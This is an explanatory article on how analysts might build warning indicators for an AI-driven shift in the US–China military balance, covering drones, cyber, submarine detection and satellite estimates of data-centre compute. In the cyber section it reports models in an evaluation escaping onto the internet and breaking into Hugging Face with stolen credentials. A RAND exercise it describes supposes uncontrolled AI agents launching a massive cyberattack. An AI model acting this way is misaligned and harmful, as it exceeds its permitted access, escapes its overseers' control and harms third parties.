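# Indicators for tracking an AI-driven shift in the great-power military balance

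## What a decisive shift would be, and what counts as an indicator

Indicators of an AI-driven shift in the military balance are observable signs that analysts use to judge whether advanced artificial intelligence is about to give one great power a decisive edge over another. These powers are usually the United States and China, which build most of the leading AI systems. Governments want such signs early because armed forces take years to change, and a state that first encounters a rival's new capability in battle has little time to respond. Researchers have proposed signs ranging from the number of AI chips in a country to the performance of its drones in war.

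The military balance between two states is their relative ability to achieve their aims by force against each other in a stated theatre and scenario. A decisive shift is a change in that balance large enough that one side could win or coerce the other where before it could not. Because this threshold depends on outcomes, a state might double the quality of its AI without causing a decisive shift if it still could not get an army across a defended strait. A modest improvement might be enough if the contest was already close.

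### The balance in a particular place

Brookings' *Who holds the advantage*, a July 2026 exchange, shows how much the theatre matters. Three specialists answered the same questions about the United States and China and came to rather different verdicts.

Michael O'Hanlon compares the American and Chinese militaries worldwide and concludes that China is not close to parity. In addition to the American lead under the sea, he lists ten fields in which the United States is ahead, including special operations, air combat, aircraft carriers, long-range logistics and nuclear weapons. John Culver, a specialist on the Chinese military, accepts much of that list but asks which items would matter in a war over Taiwan. In such a war, he gives more weight to China's factories and to its missiles, which can reach every American base, port and airfield from Okinawa to beyond Guam. If the outcome depended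 on which side ran out of key munitions first, he thinks China would almost certainly have the advantage. Bruce Jones looks at control of particular domains. He thinks that inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, China has the upper hand in surface naval warfare and air defence, while the United States keeps critical advantages under the sea and in space.

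Much of the disagreement between Culver and O'Hanlon comes from measuring different things. Even the comparison of navy size depends on the measure, since China has more ships but the American fleet has about twice the tonnage. O'Hanlon adds that the value of the American advantages would depend on whether China opened with an invasion, a blockade or a campaign of air and missile strikes, and he has judged the blockade too close to call. They also disagree about nuclear deterrence, which Culver lists among the areas where the two sides have become more comparable and where O'Hanlon sees a huge American advantage.

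The exchange mentions artificial intelligence by name only once, as an aid to Chinese cyberattacks on American space systems. But the three readings imply quite different indicators. If Jones is right, AI that made submarines easier to find would weaken the advantage American plans most depend on. Culver expects many of the drones that have succeeded in Ukraine to be irrelevant to Taiwan unless Chinese troops are already ashore in large numbers, so a surge in production of those drones would be weak evidence about a war over Taiwan.

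### Gradual gain, breakout and decisive strategic advantage

People who write about AI and the balance of power use the same words for at least three different events.

The mildest possibility is a gradual gain in military effectiveness. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, class AI with the steam engine, electricity and the computer as a general-purpose technology, and argue that such technologies affect military effectiveness broadly and after a delay. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar view, the "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over a large share of human work but gives no state a weapon that can prevail over all the others. For a gradual gain to move the balance, one side has to spread AI through its forces and industry faster than the other. This is difficult, because a slow change gives the rival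 time to copy it, but it is possible. On Jones's account, China has already won the upper hand in parts of the western Pacific by ordinary accumulation.

A breakout is a rapid gain in capability, possibly hidden, that gives rivals little time to respond. Jim Mitre of RAND, a policy research organisation, described one to the US Senate in 2025 when discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive work. His example was a "wonder weapon" so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that its first strike would disable any cyber retaliation. He thought such a weapon could disrupt the balance in key theatres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that lets a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. The paper's candidates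 for such an advantage include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure.

A breakout requires a jump in at least one capability that matters in the theatre, and the means to use it before the other side adapts. The jump in capability need not come from a jump in AI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of military planning. Suppose a tempting move turns out badly only at the eighth decision after it. An opponent who can see eight decisions ahead can use that move to trap a planner who can see only seven. Steady growth in computing power might deepen planning by one decision at a time, with little visible effect until planning is deep enough to reveal such traps. The same paper describes "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few narrow fields, such as cybersecurity, and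 unremarkable elsewhere. A general measure of AI progress could miss it entirely.

The most extreme claim is that AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power, and to keep that position indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues describe much the same thing as a "strategic monopoly" that upends the nuclear balance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to spread the idea in his 2024 essays. Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows. AI systems come to do most AI research, so human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress. The leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, and a small lead widens until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its systems for weapons research and production, and becomes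 able to disarm its rivals quickly and at little cost.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names two conditions for a decisive military advantage of this kind. The leap in military capability must be extremely rapid or discontinuous, since otherwise other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack (a second strike).

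Most of the doubt concerns the nuclear condition. In a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the policy analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy set out three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to make retaliation ineffective. Submarines make the first especially hard. Seawater blocks radar, the boats are very quiet, and an attacker would have to find all of them at the same moment, since a single survivor might carry as many as 200 warheads. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, adds that the attacker could never rehearse the strike, while the defender could cut its command systems off from outside networks, deploy decoys, or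 smuggle warheads past a missile shield. He concludes that even a state with a large lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Others are less sure. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead could change the logic of nuclear deterrence, and Lalwani grants that a very fast take-off in AI might do so too. Nearly all of Fearon's countermeasures depend on the defender knowing that it needs them, so his case is weakest against a threat that matures in secret within months. Patell and Guest think it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, which seems right, since nobody can test the argument.

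A shift could be decisive before that dispute is resolved. Fearon's claim is about taking territory from a state that has nuclear weapons, and Taiwan has none. A breakout that let China land and supply an army there, or let the United States reliably sink the invasion fleet on its way, would be decisive in that theatre even if it left both countries' nuclear arsenals intact.

### From chips to combat

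RAND (2026) treats the race to develop AGI and the race to gain military power from AI as separate contests. A causal chain connects them, roughly as follows.

1. A country obtains AI chips, and the electricity to run them.
2. Developers use the chips for training runs, the long computations that produce AI models.
3. Some of the models can do work of military value, such as finding flaws in software.
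4. Models take over part of research, including research on AI itself.
5. The state gains access to the models, by contract or by compulsion.
6. Commanders revise their doctrine, the principles by which they plan to fight, and ministries order new systems.
7. Factories build those systems in quantity.
8. Units train with them and learn to keep them working.
9. The systems change results in combat.

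The chain also has a loop in it, since automated research can yield better chips and better models.

An early link can change for years while a later one does not, partly because different people control them. In the United States, private companies build the leading models. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations describes in *The AI Balance of Power* how the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk while its model was supporting American operations in Iran. This dispute would not show up in an indicator that counts only chips and models.

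Armed forces may also fail to absorb what they have. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation, and compared a force that cannot assimilate it to a man at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Fearon gives the example of drone swarms. Even if AI produces a brilliant design for one, people still have to set up factories and production processes, which involves a thousand small policy decisions, and turning the product into something a military can use takes thousands more. People in different parts of the organisation want different things from each decision, and more intelligence at the design stage does not resolve these disagreements.

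Large weapons programmes are also slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class missile submarine, whose first boat formally began construction in 2020 and is due to be completed in 2031. Even modest changes to existing nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

This slowness also limits the defender, so it should not be reassuring. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By the time the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class boats first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that boat's service life. An attacker may also be able to skip some of the links between a capable model and an effect in war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025),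 a study of how states might verify limits on AI, considers capping the physical build-out of forces to preserve the balance, but warns that AI might improve military capability without any new physical systems. The obvious candidate is cyberattack, which could affect a war without anything being manufactured, so production figures would not reveal the shift.

Identifying a shift also requires comparing both countries' movement along their chains. The balance is relative, so it may not change if both sides advance at the same pace.

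### The terms of measurement

An indicator is something observable whose presence or level changes the probability that a particular development is under way. If a navy cancels a class of submarine halfway through construction, that is an indicator that it no longer trusts the submarines to stay hidden, though a budget crisis might explain the same decision. How far an indicator should move an analyst's opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the development is under way divided by its probability if it is not.

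A leading indicator changes before fielded military power does. For example, a large order for drone engines comes before any unit has the drones. A lagging indicator changes only after fielded power has changed, so it is more useful for confirming a shift than for warning of one. An example is a sharp rise in the share of targets that an army's drones hit in battle.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that analysts use in place of one they cannot observe directly. A country's share of the world's AI computing often serves as a proxy for its strength in AI. Segal puts the US share of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025, and China's at 15 percent. These figures do not measure how much of that capacity either military could use.

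Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models; a company that doubles its stock of identical chips has doubled its compute. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the performance of one H100 chip from the American firm Nvidia. A data centre with 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, therefore has 100,000 H100-equivalents. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so if that data centre trained a model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of full speed, the run would come to

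100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Such sums can give a false sense of precision, because AI is much harder to count than ships or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that it "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) nevertheless proposes to treat it like air power, scoring a nation on its raw computing power, on whether it keeps pace with each new generation of models, and on the breadth and depth of its stock of models. But chips, unlike fighter aircraft, can switch between civilian and military work within a day. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, call the two uses virtually indistinguishable, which makes it easy for a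 state to hide one behind the other. Katzke and Futerman disagree in part, since they expect a project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, to stand out from civilian work. A model's strength also isn't fixed, because tasks it fails when it reasons briefly may come within reach when its operator uses more computing power on them. Pruet and colleagues warn that a discovery made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to see from outside.

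## Writing indicators that can give warning

Indications and warning is the branch of intelligence that monitors a prepared list of indicators to detect threats before they arrive. It developed around efforts to spot preparations for war that an enemy was trying to hide, and much of its method applies to AI. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025), Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy describe the aim as giving policymakers as much time as possible to prepare a response through diplomacy, deterrence or defence.

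### The procedure

The best-known manual is Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise*. Grabo was a researcher for the US Watch Committee, the government's warning body, throughout its existence from 1950 to 1975, and saw warning fail over Korea, Hungary, Cuba and Czechoslovakia. In her account, an indicator list sets out the steps an adversary should or may take to prepare for hostilities. Analysts write it before any crisis, drawing on general logic, the adversary's doctrine and its behaviour in earlier crises.

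The analyst starts with a hypothesis that names an actor, an aim, a place and a date, such as "China will be able to land an army on Taiwan by next summer." A vaguer claim, such as "China is becoming more aggressive," would be hard to disprove. The analyst then lists what the adversary would have to do for the hypothesis to be true, such as gathering ships, fuel, ammunition and blood for the wounded.

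The analyst has to translate each of these acts into something that a person or a sensor could observe. If the act is preparing to carry troops on civilian ferries, a satellite could photograph ferries leaving their usual routes and gathering near army bases. Because ferries also leave their routes for repairs, the analyst sets a threshold, such as thirty large ferries off their routes in the same week with no announced exercise. Finally, the analyst names a collector, the office that will watch for the sign, and sets how often it will look and a date to review the entry.

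Naming a collector makes it clear who is responsible for watching an indicator. CIA guidance, quoted in the editor's note to a paper by Jack Davis (2003), holds that "every analyst is a warning analyst". This is a good attitude for an agency to encourage, but if everyone is responsible for an indicator, each person can assume that a colleague is watching it.

Lists of indicators soon grow too long to watch, so analysts rank the entries. Proactive Worldwide (2019), a consultancy that teaches a similar method to businesses, scores timeliness from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the information appears less than a week before the event or during it, and the consultancy values scores of 4 and 5 most because they leave time to respond. For governments, the score depends on the response they have in mind, since six months is plenty of time to disperse aircraft but far too little to build a missile factory.

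### How warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a failed warning. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and Wohlstetter found plenty of evidence that pointed to the attack, which she called signals. But the signals were mixed with much more noise, evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. In September, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where in Pearl Harbor the American warships lay. After the attack this looked like a request for targets, but at the time officers could take it for routine spying because Japan was collecting reports on ships in other ports too. Writing a list of indicators in advance helps because it commits analysts to what would matter before they know the outcome.

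Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), is more pessimistic. He argues that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement wavers and reforms decay. In his view, the major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, for instance, officials disregarded warning indicators that contradicted finished assessments playing down the chance of war. A post-mortem called the American analysts' work "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong", according to a CIA journal article (2022). Betts pairs each of six reforms that Israelis proposed after the war with something the United States had already tried.

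The same war shows how a false alarm can weaken later warnings. Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was wrong in May, and by October he had lost the credibility to persuade his colleagues. Even a good warning can look like a false alarm, since an attacker who realises that surprise is gone may call off the attack. Betts also retells a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war that reached him, and said he had been wrong only twice. His record was excellent by a simple count of correct forecasts, but the two misses were presumably the world wars.

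People who watch AI face both dangers. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, write that indicators of a powerful change "are everywhere", and mention near-daily announcements of technical breakthroughs. That may well be true of AI in general, but an analyst cannot use a sign that appears every day to identify the day that is different. An office that raised the alarm at each announcement would soon be in Elazar's position.

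### What changes with AI

Of Grabo's three sources for an indicator list, only logic is available for an AI breakout, because no state has published a doctrine for one or carried one out in an earlier crisis. Analysts relying on logic can easily assume that the other side will do what their own side would do. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industrial constraints and government priorities have led Chinese developers to pursue different kinds of progress from their American rivals. Analysts who base their list on the habits of American laboratories might therefore watch for steps that a Chinese laboratory never needs to take.

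Classic indicator lists also rely heavily on signs of mobilisation, such as soldiers returning from leave, trains carrying tanks towards a border, and hospitals clearing their beds. An AI breakout might involve none of these, at least until very late.

An AI breakthrough might also happen inside a company. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre asked senators what the government would do if a leading AI laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. The first public sign would then be a product announcement, on a date chosen by the company. To know sooner, a government would need either an agreement with the company or its own way of testing models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI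 and key performance thresholds for the leading systems.

Software can also be copied. A navy has to build every submarine it wants, but a country whose spies stole the weights of an American model (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) would have the model without having to train it. The country would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than it would have needed to create it. A large, unexplained transfer of data out of an AI company's network might be evidence of such a theft. The company's own security team is best placed to detect the transfer, but that team doesn't work for any intelligence service.

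For these reasons, the indicators need more frequent review. Defense One (2026) reported that in July 2026 Representative Michael McCaul put China three to five months behind Mythos, a cyber-focused model from Anthropic. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that most assessments range from China already having such capabilities to China developing them in slightly less than a year. These estimates are too far apart to plan around. If the shorter ones are right, an annual review would miss the whole period in which China catches up. A list that covers cyber models therefore needs a review at least every three months, though a list about shipyards can wait longer.

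### Three pathways

The hypothesis "China achieves an AI breakout" is too broad to produce a useful list of indicators, because what China would have to do depends on the kind of breakout. Three kinds come up often, and each needs its own indicators. The thresholds below are illustrative, and an analyst would replace them with figures for the forces involved.

#### Cheap autonomous mass

In this version, one side has so many low-cost drones that the defender runs out of interceptors first. AI helps because a drone that steers itself doesn't need its own pilot and can keep going when jamming cuts its radio link. A hypothesis for Taiwan might be that by the end of 2028 China will be able to send more self-guiding drones across the strait, every day for two weeks, than the defenders can shoot down. China would have to build the aircraft, fit them with processors, train units to launch them in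 large groups and store them within range. That suggests four indicators:

- Manufacturers receive orders for engines and onboard processors in matching quantities, for airframes that can cross the strait, about 130 kilometres at its narrowest.
- In an exercise, one crew controls at least fifty drones while another unit jams them.
- Storage and launch sites for several thousand drones appear on the coast facing Taiwan.
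- Units begin to use up drones in training and draw replacements as they would with ammunition.

This pathway most resembles an old-fashioned mobilisation and leaves the most physical evidence. However, its warning threshold depends on the strength of the defence. If Taiwan doubled its stock of interceptors, the same Chinese stockpile would be less alarming.

#### A sudden cyber capability

Cyber weapons have so far been less decisive in war than some people expected. Sulmeyer (2026) examines why in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper. In a shorter summary, he writes that attackers have struggled to predict an operation's effects with confidence, work through complex classification structures, and assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI to ease mainly the shortage of experts.

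This gives the analyst something to work with, since a state preparing a strategic cyberattack would have to get round each constraint. A NATO research group reached a similar view of cyber forecasting in general and concluded that predicting an adversary's operations is complex but that analysts can break the problem into parts. Four indicators follow from doing so:

- One Chinese state-linked group works inside several times as many networks in a month as it ever has before, with no sign that it has recruited more people.
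- A Chinese institute buys the control equipment that American ports and railways use, and builds a range on which to attack it.
- Chinese ministries hurriedly patch or replace some widely used software before anyone has published a flaw in it. A state that had found many such flaws would want to protect itself before using them.
- A Chinese model breaks into realistic networks while human defenders are trying to stop it.

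Another intrusion into infrastructure would be weak evidence of a new AI capability, because such intrusions began well before the present generation of AI models. In May 2023 the US government formally warned about Volt Typhoon, which Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) describes as an extensive web of Chinese state-sponsored penetration of American infrastructure. Sabotage of this kind would matter a great deal in a war, and Defense One notes that officials have long warned that China could use it against the ports, railways and airports that carry American troops overseas. A jump in the number or speed of intrusions would be stronger evidence of a new capability, provided that defenders can still detect them. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. If so, the number of known intrusions might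 fall even as the capability grows.

Expertise is already becoming less of a constraint. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had found a way onto the internet and used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. CSIS's *Red Kraken* treats the incident as an early sign of a new age of cyber strategy. The models were American, so the incident is evidence of what the technology can do, not of China's current capabilities.

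#### A threat to nuclear forces through better sensing

The remaining pathway is tracking missile submarines at sea. The attacker must find all of them at once, so the threshold is much higher than it first appears. Suppose eight boats are at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of tracking each, independently of the others. The chance of tracking all eight is then 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43 percent. To reach 92 percent, the attacker would need a 99 percent chance for each boat. Assuming independence probably makes the defender look safer than it is, since a method that works on one submarine is likely to work on its sister ships.

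AI would contribute by picking faint traces of a submarine out of large amounts of sensor data. The attacker would still have to put sensors in the water, learn from them and acquire the weapons to use the result. The signs might be these:

- A rival lays seabed listening arrays, or keeps large numbers of unmanned craft, in the waters that missile submarines cross on their way to patrol.
- Its ships and aircraft turn up near submarines on patrol more often than chance would explain.
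- It orders enough long-range anti-submarine weapons to attack every boat at once.
- Its specialists in AI and ocean sensing stop publishing while their institutes continue to expand.

An array by itself is weak evidence, because navies also lay arrays to protect their own submarines. The encounters are better evidence, but only the navy that owns the submarines knows where they were, so an outside researcher could never collect the data.

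### What one sign is worth

None of these signs would prove that a breakout was under way. To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability, an analyst also needs a starting probability, or prior.

Say that an analyst gives a 5 percent chance to a Chinese cyber breakout being under way. Some sign would appear 80 percent of the time if it were, and 20 percent of the time if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4. If the sign appears, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

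(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 17 percent.

Counting cases shows why the figure is much lower than many people expect. Out of 1,000 such situations, a breakout is under way in 50, and the sign appears in 40 of them. It also appears in 190 of the other 950. An analyst who sounded the alarm every time the sign appeared would be right in 40 cases out of 230.

If the analyst looks properly and does not find the sign, the probability falls from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent. The absence of the sign is evidence only if someone looked for it, which is another reason to name a collector.

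A rarer sign can be stronger evidence when it appears. A sign that appears in only 20 percent of breakouts but in 1 percent of other situations has a ratio of 20, so seeing it would raise the same 5 percent probability to about 51 percent. Its absence would hardly change the estimate, because most breakouts would not produce it. A good list therefore needs both common signs, whose absence can reassure, and rare signs, whose presence can alarm, although combining them creates other problems.

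Balakrishnan and colleagues identify rarity and patchy data as one of the main obstacles to predicting major geopolitical events. There are no past cases of AI breakouts, so the 80 and 20 percent figures are judgements. If the sign would really appear 40 percent of the time without a breakout, rather than 20, seeing it raises the probability only to about 10 percent. The calculation is still worth doing because two analysts who disagree about the result can find out whether they differ over the prior or over how often the sign appears without a breakout, and then look for evidence on that point.

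### From a vague indicator to a testable one

"Growing Chinese interest in AI-enabled cyber operations" is a poor warning indicator, though it could easily end up on a watch list. It would be true in almost any month, whether or not a breakout was under way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should not change anyone's assessment. It also has no threshold, so two analysts could read the same news and disagree about whether it had occurred.

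A testable version might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | By the end of 2027 China can disrupt American military deployments through cyberattacks that AI systems largely carry out |
| Necessary act | Gain access to many transport networks at about the same time |
| Observable | Investigators find the same Chinese state-linked group in the control systems of US ports, railways and airports |
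| Threshold | At least 20 operators within 30 days, half of them entered through flaws nobody had published |
| Collector | The US cybersecurity agency, from monthly reports by operators and security firms |
| Review date | Every three months, and after any major Chinese model release |

The analyst should also write down how likely the indicator is to appear with a breakout and without one. If those probabilities were 40 percent and 4 percent, the ratio would be 10, and seeing the indicator would raise a 5 percent prior probability of a breakout to about 34 percent. The analyst should list rival explanations beside the probabilities. For instance, a new detection tool might uncover twenty old intrusions in the same month, so investigators would need to date each intrusion as well as count it.

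Because this indicator is precise, it would miss attackers who used stolen passwords instead of unpublished flaws, however many ports they entered. The analyst can add another indicator for that case, which is better than loosening this one until anything would trigger it.

The review matters because thresholds become outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people in offensive cyber operations and concluded that the agents' capabilities now exceed the simpler test settings used before. They also concluded that evaluators need to include active defenders, which makes testing more expensive and dependent on the defenders' skill. An indicator based on the old tests would have passed its threshold some time ago and would stay above it whatever happened next.

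### Planning for the surprise that gets through

Chorev and Predd assume that some surprises will happen anyway. They argue that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those events might take. They want national security leaders to prepare for an AI-driven crisis this decade, whether or not those leaders are optimistic about the technology. Mitre made a similar case in Senate testimony that accompanies RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked for contingency plans, including one for a technological surprise in which China gets ahead.

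RAND has built a series of exercises called *Infinite Potential* around this idea. One scenario, according to Rich Girven of RAND, is Cyber Surprise, which concerns a surprise Chinese cyber capability. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the president's senior security advisers. They receive intelligence reports about a crisis, question an expert and recommend a course of action, then repeat the process after the situation has changed.

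In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, players first faced a massive cyberattack that the government could not attribute. About a week later in game time, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A wave of fast, automated intrusions may have a high likelihood ratio for an AI-driven attack over normal activity, but a ratio near 1 for China over an AI system acting on its own. A watch list therefore also needs indicators that separate the suspects, such as prior Chinese access to the same networks or a matching change in Chinese military readiness.

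Other exercises in the series expose gaps that the warning procedure could fill. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), by Predd, Chessen and Smith, the players' choices depended on how much time they thought they had, which is what a timeliness score is meant to estimate. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which senior officials played cabinet ministers while criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials were in effect trying to set a threshold and find a collector during the emergency, since they struggled to define when the attacks amounted to a national crisis and depended on what the developer chose to share.

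A threshold is also easier to set if the government has decided what it will do once the threshold is crossed. Dennis Phua, in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), proposes four questions about any response to an AI-enabled warning: whether others can see it, whether the government can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options. He worries that a precaution such as moving forces can look like preparation for an attack and worsen the crisis. By this reasoning, the 17 percent in the worked example would justify more intelligence collection and quiet checks on ports and power stations, which are easy to reverse, but not sending a fleet.

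The exercises cannot show how likely any of these crises is. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) makes a fair complaint that the news media treat "day after" scenarios as evidence of the threat, and take the worry of serious people as a reason for everyone else to worry. An analyst who gives a Chinese cyber breakout a 5 percent chance should not change that estimate after playing through one, although the exercise may change the list of things to look for.

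In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would put less weight on forecasting the course of AI and more on measures that avoid disaster whichever course it takes. Many of the Robot Insurgency players wanted such measures, specifically secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. For example, a port that can run its cranes without its main network is better off whoever attacks it, and it can install a backup system before any indicator crosses a threshold.

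## Gathering evidence from open sources

Researchers can track many of the indicators on a watch list using open sources, meaning material that is public or for sale. Examples include commercial satellite photographs, customs data, and the notices in which Chinese universities invite bids for computers. Analysts have taken this method furthest with data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, because at least one group publishes its calculations along with its conclusions.

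### Satellite images

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually extends outside the building. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

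How much an analyst can learn from a satellite image depends on its resolution. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels ten metres across, which is enough to date when a site was cleared or a roof went up. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimetres. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the price of recent high-resolution images at hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

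Images are most useful when an analyst compares them with a company's announcements. In one of the FAS study's two cases, the firm Khazna was building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but in an image from 3 April large parts of the site still had no foundations, and the metal frame looked nearly finished only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It first promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the first phase alone. An indicator based on the first date would have crossed its threshold more than a year early.

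Images become less useful once construction ends. A working data centre changes little on the outside, and cars in the car park show only that staff are present. Heat-sensing satellites may help. SatVu launched one in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, but analysts do not yet know how much they can learn from it about data centres.

Sites that nobody has mentioned are also hard to find. After the New York Times reported on a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI located them by searching the right county for freshly cleared land. Smaller data centres may occupy ordinary commercial buildings, and Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026)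 treat figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds for much the same reason. If the database lists no data centres in a Chinese province, that is only weak evidence that the province has none.

### The compute at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates the compute at one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chip maker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye had no access to the site, and their reasoning shows how much an outsider can work out.

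The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye first excluded the North zone because its roofs had far fewer cooling towers than those in the other two zones. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times the industry average power for the same space, so a lightly cooled building is unlikely to hold many of them. This left four finished buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South.

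Next they counted the cooling units on those four buildings and estimated from the type and size of each unit how much heat it could remove. Epoch AI's formula is

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The answer was 286 megawatts. The method has worked well where Epoch AI could test it. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

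Cottier and Bye looked for signs that the buildings were operating, since capacity alone does not show this. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which spinning blades produce because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different instant. By August 2026 three of the four buildings showed such signs. A September notice from the local government recorded that the fourth was complete. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows three months to install the servers, which gives an expected start in December.

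The three working buildings may not be full, so Epoch AI multiplies their capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, and gets 170 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye inferred which chips are inside from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, since no image shows them. They assumed that a chip goes into use four months after its sale. The first building was running by June 2025, so its chips would have left Huawei by about February. It would therefore hold mostly Ascend 910C chips with some older 910Bs, and the other two buildings would hold only 910Cs. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by other equipment, 170 megawatts supports about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

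The last step is to convert these to H100-equivalents. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs at about 0.76 of an H100 (the match with the 76 percent above is a coincidence). The 910Cs therefore come to

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents,

and the older chips bring the total to about 81,000. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

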